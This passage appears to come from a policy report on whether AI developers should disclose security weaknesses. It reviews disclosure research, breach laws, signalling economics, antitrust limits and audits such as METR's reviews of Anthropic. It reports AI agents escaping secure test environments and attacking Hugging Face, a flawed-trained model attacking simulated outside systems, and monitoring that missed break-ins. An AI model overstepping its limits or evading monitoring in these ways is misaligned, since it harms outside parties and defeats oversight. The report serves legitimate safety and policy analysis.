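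Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, analysed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws that someone had announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws that the finder had first reported privately. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread to more firms and ended sooner, but the total number of attacks was about the same.

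In a summary for the LSE Business Review, they explain that attackers give up when attacks stop working, so the fact that attacks ended earlier under full disclosure suggests that it also made defenders act faster. They therefore do not think their results prove that private reporting is better. A firm that protects itself within days might prefer full disclosure, but a small firm with no security staff would then have less time before attacks began. They also found that full disclosure sped up attacks more when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers strike when security teams are busy.

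An alert records an attempt, and many attempts fail. Neither study shows how much damage publication caused or prevented.

The worked example assumes the same danger every month, but attacks may be more frequent soon after disclosure. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla, a security researcher who doubted that finding and publishing flaws does much good overall, cites work by Browne and colleagues. They found that the total number of exploits grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure, which means half of the first year's attacks arrive in the first three months. If the danger from publishing the details followed the same curve, and still reached 52.4 per cent after a year, it would already be about 31 per cent after three months, and the quick fix that looked better than secrecy would be worse.

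Later evidence on whether attackers or defenders act faster is mixed. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research covering 15 months. Attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of those months, and defenders were ahead in the other six. The researchers thought the timing of exploit code (a working program that uses the flaw) could give either side the advantage. This supports distinguishing between publishing a weakness and publishing the means to exploit it.

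### When companies admit a breach

Between 2002 and 2009, most American states passed laws that require companies to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data. These laws are a useful test of incident reporting because states adopted them at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to measure the effect of laws that force companies to report breaches. They could not count breaches before and after each law, because such a law raises the recorded number even if the true number falls. They found that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent.

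In an earlier version of the paper, where the estimate was 5.7 per cent, Romanosky and colleagues explain two ways the laws could have worked. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit or warn their bank, and companies can improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices. But victims reported the thefts themselves, and many never learn how a thief got their details, so a small average effect is hard to measure precisely.

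Aniket Kesari, a researcher at New York University, later studied which parts of the laws had an effect. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, basic disclosure requirements had small effects. Requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 per cent. Requiring them to report even low-risk breaches seemed to increase those reports by 4 per cent, possibly because people who receive too many notices stop reading them.

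These findings support reporting incidents promptly, particularly to people with the power to act on the reports. They provide less evidence about admitting a weakness that is still open. A thief can learn very little from a letter about stolen card numbers about how to rob the same company again, especially if the company has fixed the weakness. The letter's recipients can also protect themselves, which is much harder for someone who learns that an AI developer's model weights have been stolen.

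Companies listed on American stock exchanges must also tell investors about serious cyber incidents, in a filing under Item 1.05. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) compares each company's share price the day before its filing with the price five trading days after it. Prices fell on average, and fell more at smaller companies. An older study that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that share prices dropped 0.6 per cent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, but that the effect soon faded.

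When a company's share price falls, investors may be reacting to the damage already done, the way the company handled it, or the prospect of lawsuits, so the fall is not evidence of another attack. Companies also have some choice about which heading to file under. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had reported incidents since April 2024. Only 15 used Item 1.05, which is for incidents that matter financially, while 26 used a voluntary heading. A study of Item 1.05 filings therefore mostly covers the worst cases. The price falls still give companies a reason to stay quiet, even when disclosure would not help an attacker.

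### When AI finds the flaws

Most of this research describes a time when a skilled person needed days or weeks to find a serious flaw. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, or about 22 for every one marked as fixed. Some of the reports are presumably recent, and maintainers may have repaired flaws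 that the ledger does not yet mark as fixed, but a backlog this large makes a short deadline hard to meet.

AI makes secrecy less valuable, because an attacker with a good model may find the flaw without being told. If this raised the monthly risk from a secret gap in the worked example from 2 to 5 per cent, the total risk over 12 months would be 46 per cent, not far below the 52 per cent from publishing the details and fixing nothing sooner. But AI also makes publication more dangerous if repairs take longer, or if models can turn a patch or a vague announcement into a working attack. Withholding the details of an announced flaw gives less protection when a model can quickly find them.

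According to VulnCheck, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has so far stayed near 1.4 per cent. Attackers evidently lack the time or motive to exploit most of the flaws they could read about. This is only partly reassuring, because if the share holds while the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number exploited also doubles. Attackers also choose flaws for what they can gain. A flaw that gives access to the weights of a leading model would be among the most valuable targets, so its chance of being exploited is probably far higher than 1.4 per cent.

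AI changes the case for secrecy less when the weakness is in how a developer protects its model weights. A model can search a program's code for flaws, but it cannot examine a company's access rules from outside. If hackers get in, though, AI agents could help them explore the network faster, so the developer's secrets would not last as long.

### Attacks that followed a developer's own disclosure

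None of the incidents at AI developers described earlier has a known link to a weakness that the developer had published. This is weak evidence that disclosure is safe. Suppose that Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not stop state hackers had raised the monthly chance of a successful attack from 2 to 6 per cent. The company would still have had a 54 per cent chance of getting through the ten months to December without one, compared with 82 per cent if the admission had made no difference. Ten months without a successful attack would favour "no difference" by only about 1.5 to 1. If the public hears about only half of successful attacks, ten months without a reported one would favour it by about 1.2 to 1.

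Even a known attack would be hard to trace to a disclosure. Intruders seldom explain how they chose a target, and an attack discovered after a Risk Report might have begun before it. Developers have mostly published general limits and faults they had already fixed, while redacting details that might help an attacker. The lack of attacks linked to these disclosures is therefore almost no evidence of what would happen if developers published the redacted details. It is some evidence against the idea that a general admission immediately attracts many careless attackers, since such attackers are easier to notice.

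Developers could collect better evidence. They could count suspicious logins, phishing emails to staff and probes of sensitive systems in the weeks before and after each security report, and compare the change with the usual variation. The fake weights that Anthropic planned to install could be especially useful because they would work much like a honeypot. A rise in attempts after publication would be a warning even if all of them failed. A developer could share the overall change without revealing where the decoys are.

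## Whether candour earns trust and helps developers coordinate

A developer that admits a weakness takes on some extra risk of attack, but it might hope that customers will trust it more or that rivals will check their own systems for the same fault. Economists found in the early 1980s that whether a seller gains by telling buyers the truth about its product depends mostly on whether the buyers can check.

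### When silence looks bad

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers that can prove the quality of their goods at no cost. To apply their argument to AI developers, suppose that security quality runs from 0 to 100, that developers are spread evenly along the scale, and that customers learn a developer's score only if the developer proves it. If every developer stays silent, customers assume that each one scores 50, the average. Any developer above 50 then does better by proving its score. Once those developers have done so, customers infer that the silent ones average 25, so every developer above 25 proves its score too. This continues until only the worst developer has no reason to prove its score, and customers treat silence as a sign of weak security.

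Disclosing security is not free, though. Staff have to write the report, critics and lawyers will pick through it, and it may help an attacker. Let *c* be the total cost, in the same points as the score. A developer that scores *q* ends up with *q* − *c* if it discloses. If it keeps quiet, customers credit it with the average score of the silent group. When everyone below a threshold *t* is silent, that average is *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

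*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosing | Who discloses | Score that customers assume for a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically everyone | 0 |
| 10 | Developers above 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Developers above 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | Nobody | 50 |

Fear of attack increases what a developer expects to lose by disclosing its weaknesses, which makes silence easier to excuse. If customers think disclosure takes 10 points off a developer's score, they will give a silent developer a score of 10, but if they think it takes off 30, they will give it 30. A developer that really scores 5 therefore gains 20 points by convincing them that disclosure is more dangerous, whether or not it is. Better developers lose points. One that scores 50 would disclose if that took off 10 points, and end up with 40. If disclosure really takes off 30, it stays silent and customers rate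 it at 30, the same as the developer that scores 5.

In the table, disclosure is assumed to harm every developer equally. If the main harm is the help it gives attackers, a developer with few weaknesses should be harmed less. Suppose the harm is 30 points for a developer that scores 0 and falls steadily to nothing for one that scores 100. The threshold for disclosing then drops from 60 to 37.5, and customers should assume that a silent developer scores about 19. So "our security is excellent, but too dangerous to discuss" is a fairly weak excuse for silence. It is a better excuse for not discussing defences against top state hackers, since probably no developer scores well against them.

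Customers also have to know that a developer had something to disclose. If they trust a company equally whether it searched its test records and found nothing or never searched at all, the company may do better by not searching.

Real security reports also fall well short of a proven score, because a developer can publish hundreds of accurate pages and leave out the worst. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive conceding this about his own company's reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The customers in Grossman and Milgrom's theory would assume the worst about anything missing, but real customers may not notice the omission.

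### When nobody can check

In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied statements that a speaker can make freely and nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk. They found that cheap talk can still inform listeners, but only to the extent that speaker and listener want the same thing. Applied to the same scale, their standard example shows that a developer that wants customers to overestimate its score by 10 points can credibly tell them whether it scores above or below 30. It can't credibly be more precise, because customers know it would exaggerate. If it wants them to overestimate its score by 25 points or more, they can learn nothing from what it says.

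Most companies want customers to think as well of them as possible, so customers should ignore an unsupported claim to have industry-leading security. But if two rival developers run the same software and one warns the other about a flaw in it, the recipient can reasonably believe the warning without proof, because the sender would gain very little from a false alarm. Developers should therefore find it much easier to exchange warnings than to convince anyone that their own security is good.

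### What candour has earned so far

The blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of such reports, called Anthropic's August Risk Report a "moderately positive update overall". Thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. This fits the theory, since thezvi had already assumed the worst about what Anthropic wasn't saying, and the truth was a little better.

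But the report also left thezvi, who had expected stronger arguments, less confident that Anthropic's models were low-risk. Anthropic rated the risk of its models deliberately causing serious harm as low, while thezvi leaned towards medium. When Anthropic argued that its monitoring would catch badly behaved models, thezvi replied that the monitoring had missed the break-ins during Anthropic's own tests, which the company had also disclosed. After reading the report, thezvi trusted Anthropic's honesty more but its competence less. Companies that publish their failures may have to accept that trade-off, and few customers will read the 186-page report before forming an opinion.

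Candid developers also give their critics more to question. Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic which models and dates its 141,006 test runs covered, which he could not have done if the company had never published the number. Public statements can also figure in lawsuits. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a suit that subscribers filed in September after the companies' leaders publicly supported slowing AI development. But Anthropic and OpenAI make some of the most widely used models and would attract attention however little they said, so it is hard to know how much of the scrutiny is due to their candour.

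OpenAI continued to disclose incidents after the criticism. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI said its agents had again escaped a secure test environment the previous weekend and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

Evidence about customers and investors is thin. Karpf (2026), a critic of letting AI companies police themselves, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in mid-September that Anthropic was winning the commercial race. It had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had disclosed its eleven-month filter failure about a month earlier, so the admission had evidently not ruined the business. The disclosure may still have lost or won Anthropic some contracts. Its shares were not yet trading, so there was no daily price to show how investors reacted. Customers also choose a model for its abilities and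 price, which could easily hide a modest effect of candour in either direction.

Developers could measure that effect by comparing cancellations and new contracts before and after each disclosure. Pollsters could tell half of their respondents that a company had admitted a fault, tell the other half nothing, and ask both groups how much they trusted the company. Without such results, there is little evidence that candour either wins customers or drives them away.

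Amodei thinks the effect on recruitment is strong. In the second part of his essay on pacing, he writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. This is plausible, because engineers are probably better than customers at judging a security report and rivals compete hard to hire them. But Amodei gives no figures, and the policy he describes flatters his own company. His claim is also about responsible practices in general, and a recruit who admires a strong safeguard may be less impressed by an honest account of a failed one.

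### A disclosure that led to others

The gain from coordination is easier to see. OpenAI's July announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records and find three incidents it had missed. That search prompted Irregular, the testing company, to tell OpenAI about a break-in by one of OpenAI's models.

Both OpenAI's admission and the details it gave were useful. Anthropic's models had escaped because of a wrong setting, but OpenAI's had escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic therefore concluded in August that it had to make its test environments harder to escape as well as check their settings, and it moved its high-risk hacking tests to more strongly isolated environments. It also tested its models in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. A model deliberately trained on flawed tasks attacked simulated outside systems, while the ordinary models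 tested did not misbehave to the same degree.

Anthropic then published rules it had asked its outside testers to follow, which other developers can copy. By default, tests should have no internet access, and testers should confirm this before every test. Testers should also instruct the model not to use the internet, rather than only telling it that it has no access, since that may be untrue. A monitor should stop any run in which the model strays from its target.

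OpenAI's warning did not prevent an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in tests that began four days later. The institute may have thought the warning irrelevant, because it described an escape from a sealed environment and the institute had deliberately left its own environment open. OpenAI did not publish its fuller account, which might have made the danger clearer, until a month later. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged every leading AI company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

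OpenAI could have told Anthropic privately. Anthropic would have had good reason to believe it, and might have done the same search without the publicity. But OpenAI would have had to guess who else was running similar tests. The public announcement reached people OpenAI might not have thought to call, and made it harder for other developers to justify not looking. One episode can't show how often disclosure has this effect, but this is the clearest benefit that AI developers' candour has produced so far.

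### Why a slowdown needs proof

An agreement to slow down is much harder to sustain than an exchange of warnings. Each developer would like the others to slow down while it carries on, so each has an incentive to overstate its own caution. The others therefore have little reason to believe a promise they cannot check.

Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise from its current policy, arguing that if only careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace. Instead, it makes some commitments about "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress, that depend on what it knows about its competitors.

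| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that its own risks are contained | To match or exceed those competitors' protections, delaying as needed |
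| One competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second commitment requires strong evidence because it covers every relevant competitor. Suppose there are four, and Anthropic is 90 per cent sure of each one's protections. If these doubts are independent, it can be only about 66 per cent sure of all four. Anthropic concedes that "in many cases, we will not have enough information" to tell whether a commitment applies, and that it will have to use its judgement. It also says it may pause in other circumstances.

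Under this arrangement, a competitor that can prove its security is good may oblige Anthropic to wait until its own security is as good. A competitor that admits its security is poor, or says nothing about it, releases Anthropic from the second commitment. Admissions of weakness may prompt rivals to look for the same fault, but they do little to persuade rivals to slow down, which takes checkable evidence of good security. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in finding its competitors' evidence unconvincing.

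Weight security matters especially to a slowdown because a thief would not be bound by it. If five developers agree to hold back and someone steals the best model from one of them, the other four have lost time to a competitor that never agreed to slow down. Anthropic recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4 for developers of highly capable models. It adds that companies inside a credible industry-wide safety regime would need to defend their weights only against those outside it, not against one another. Before relaxing its defences against the others, a company would have to know that they were following the rules.

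Amodei proposed in September that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check such promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. In November, Amodei reported that the company had begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry.

### What developers tell one another

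Developers already exchange some warnings privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 all six agreed to warn one another about new ways of defeating their safeguards, attempts to break into or tamper with their models, and model abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers were not part of the agreement. The warnings are confidential, so the public can't count them or see which company sends the most. Members can generally believe the warnings they receive, but they have less reason to send embarrassing ones. Aviation regulators have tackled this problem by protecting people who report mistakes.

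Cooperation among developers widened in 2026. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from September that OpenAI had been working with Google and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described reported plans for a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

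American antitrust law limits how far developers can coordinate, because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety may not count as one of those benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings.

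Developers can share technical warnings and still compete. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the sharing was properly designed. The legal risk and the need for proof both grow as developers move from discussing security to discussing their commercial plans.

| What one developer tells another | Can the other believe it without checking? | Likely antitrust risk |
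|---|---|---|
| There is a flaw in software we both use | Usually | Low |
| Our test environment failed, and this is how | Usually | Low |
| Our weights are well protected | Not if an agreement to slow down depends on it | Fairly low, if it reveals nothing about products or prices |
| We will delay our next model if you delay yours | No | High |

### The September lawsuit

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California federal court on 18 September 2026. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three responded favourably in public. They argue that a slower pace makes their subscriptions worth less.

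*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement signed by senior staff at several developers. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs object to an agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to each company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

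The plaintiffs must show an actual agreement, and similar public statements alone are not usually enough. But the case could discourage openness. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver. A cautious lawyer might now advise executives to say less about coordination and to avoid any meeting where a discussion of security could turn to release dates. The suit does not name Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "certainly wants no part" of a pact, according to Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*.

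Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies don't need to wait for one. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, takes a similar view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. A bill that would cover only the sharing of threat information may already exist. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) attributes one to Senators Banks and Schiff in July.

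The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts, quoted anonymously, about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. Such agreements carry much more legal risk than warnings about flaws. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another thought the existing rules were enough and that a standards body could work within them.

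Several of the experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they describe. Developers could ask for one covering only security information, such as the flaws they find, the attacks they detect and the results of outside inspections. They would have to describe the exchange in some detail, and the department normally publishes its letters, so the public would also learn more about what developers tell one another.

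## Whether outsiders can check a security claim

Members of the public can check only a small share of the claims AI developers publish about their models. *From Claim to Check*, by Chaudhury, took 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers and examined whether a reader could validate each one using only what the developer had released with it. About 13, or 21 per cent, were directly verifiable. The others were not, mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described its procedure, or outsiders had no access to the developer's test setting.

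The study was a proof of concept with a small sample, so the true share could easily be 12 or 30 per cent. Claims about the security of model weights would probably do worse, since outsiders cannot test them without the developer's permission. Still, ambiguous wording is easy to fix, because a developer can usually say exactly what it is promising without telling attackers anything useful.

### The cloud-provider dispute

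In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic probably could not keep its model weights from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic had made an ambiguous promise to withstand corporate espionage teams. Claude was available in many regions of these companies' clouds, so Habryka inferred that its weights sat in many ordinary data centres. Outsiders could not enter these to check, but he thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras there, or access logs that the host could not alter. If a senior executive at the host ordered a theft, he argued, staff could get to a machine that held the weights, and a competent team with unlimited physical access could probably copy them. Anthropic had itself published a paper on how to make this much harder, but most of the measures in it were not yet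 standard practice.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and that he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether that meant the hosts could not extract the weights even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that a May 2025 policy update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Habryka said Clinton also made some short comments off the record. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that the hosts had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve it.

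Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that Karnofsky's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, and cited a US government definition of insider threats to support his reading. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

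Habryka's argument about the wording was stronger, because few readers of a promise to stop corporate spies would guess that it didn't cover the companies with the easiest access. Karnofsky may still be right that the danger is small. Habryka himself estimated only about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year.

Outsiders could not settle whether the weights were safe without reading confidential contracts, inspecting the data centres and, with the host's consent, trying to copy weights from a machine. Under Anthropic's reading of "insider", weak security at the data centres would not have broken its promise, so inspecting them could not have shown whether it had kept that promise. Anyone checking a security claim therefore has to establish what it covers before testing whether it is true.

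### What a certificate proves

Technology companies most often answer questions about their security with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. For example, if a second employee must approve access to model weights, the accountants might pick 25 access requests from the period and check whether each has that approval.

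That would be real evidence about one of the ten controls Anthropic lists. But the company writes the description of the system being examined and chooses the controls meant to satisfy the criteria. It also normally shows the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so the public learns little more than that the report exists.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. A certifier checks that the company identifies its risks, decides how to treat each one, assigns responsibility for the work and reviews the results. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller checks in between. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and it can leave out any of the standard's listed controls if it justifies doing so.

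Neither document specifies which attackers the company can stop. A developer could hold both and still have its model weights stolen by a competent criminal group, and two developers with the same certificates could differ by several RAND security levels.

Sampling also limits what examiners can find. Suppose a developer keeps weights on 200 servers, five of which lack an important control, and an examiner inspects 20 servers at random. The chance of finding at least one of the faulty servers is about 41 per cent. A faulty server that everybody has forgotten, like the stray copy in RAND's example, won't be on the list from which the examiner draws the sample, so the examiner has no chance of finding it this way.

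### Hired attackers and bounties

A security red team might find the forgotten server, because its members try any attack that could work instead of starting from the company's list. Brundage and colleagues describe how such testers search for unexpected failures and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own, while the company fixes what they find.

When a red team gets in, it proves that the weakness exists. When it fails, it proves much less. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still consistent with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is

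1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After ten failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. It would take about 300 failed attempts to rule out a rate above 1 per cent. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, and attempts by the same team are far from independent. Hired testers also have less freedom than some attackers, because companies generally forbid them to bribe or threaten staff, and a foreign state might do both. To judge a claim that a developer "passed" a red-team exercise, a reader therefore needs to know who the testers were, how long they had and what was off limits.

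In a bug bounty, a company pays anyone who reports a flaw that meets its terms. Bounties attract many people with different methods and can run all year. But when a bounty draws few reports, it is hard to tell whether there are few flaws, the reward is too small, or hardly anyone tried.

Anthropic's own results show that a company relying on a bounty alone can overestimate the strength of its filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company's automated attacker did at least as well as the best bounty entry in every test of the biological-weapons filters, and it needed only one or two days. The bounty hunters had weeks or months.

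### Four levels of audit

In an external review, outsiders read a developer's written argument and whatever supporting evidence it shares, and judge whether the argument holds. In a full audit, the auditors decide what to examine and check the company's statements against its records, its systems and what its staff say. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose range from something close to an external review to something like an arms-control inspection.

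| Level | Access the auditors need | Time and cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Several versions of one model through the developer's interface, with filters on and off; some internal documents; written statements from staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
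| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; security documents; past incidents; interviews across teams | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Full access to all models; training data and detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision; relevant internal messages | Several years, with continuous monitoring; several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
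| AAL-4, very high assurance | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; several independent teams; inspections at short notice; physical tests of hardware | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |

AAL-1 auditors rely largely on what the company tells them, while AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. For example, AAL-2 auditors might rerun some of the company's internal tests or compare its release checklist with the record of a particular release. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year. They guessed that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

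An AAL-2 audit would probably establish whether Anthropic's ten controls exist and usually work, but it would not show that nobody has stolen the weights. An intruder who could hide from the security team for years could probably also hide from an auditor for a few months.

An audit can also be accurate but miss a weakness outside the part of the system it examined. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its public service well but its stored model weights poorly. Auditors who examined only the service could truthfully report that it was secure, and a thief could still steal the model. Auditors could have missed Anthropic's eleven-month filter failure just as easily. If they had tested the filters on the ordinary product, they would have found them working, while contractors on another platform used the models without them.

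Under one proposal, if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors would treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do. This would make it harder for a company to keep its worst system out of an audit by calling it too sensitive to show.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done the most detailed public checks of a developer's risk reports so far, starting with Anthropic's pilot report in 2025. METR (2025) drew on the report's redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count METR's check among the first AAL-1 audits.

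In February 2026, METR began reviewing Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers all five passages that Anthropic had redacted. Anthropic had justified four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had justified the fifth on public safety grounds, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label. METR thought that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one. This is decent evidence that Anthropic was not using those redactions to hide bad news.

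METR also put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic. In one answer, Anthropic revealed that an experiment in the report had methodological faults and had probably overstated what the model could do. That slightly eased METR's concern about the result but made it expect more undetected faults elsewhere in the report. Readers of the public report had no way to know about the problem. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published its other private disclosures. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, and after Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones.

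METR's next review was less favourable, and covered the section of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating dangerous research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

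Five of the 16 participants gave higher answers at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it had to trust Anthropic's account.

On 8 May, METR (2026) reported that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating research. Anthropic was expected to correct its description of the survey. By then, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover.

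METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from either review or veto its publication. Anthropic made very little use of these powers. METR reworded one minor point in the first review, and Anthropic removed nothing from the second. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that each review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact information but not veto publication.

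These reviews show that outsiders with access can find errors that the public can't, and can publish unwelcome conclusions. But neither review tested the ten controls on model weights, so METR's agreement that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is not evidence that its weights are hard to steal.

### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the limits on their work. OpenAI had planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

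The researchers agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded most of the questions relevant to how secure OpenAI was. It didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its security, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

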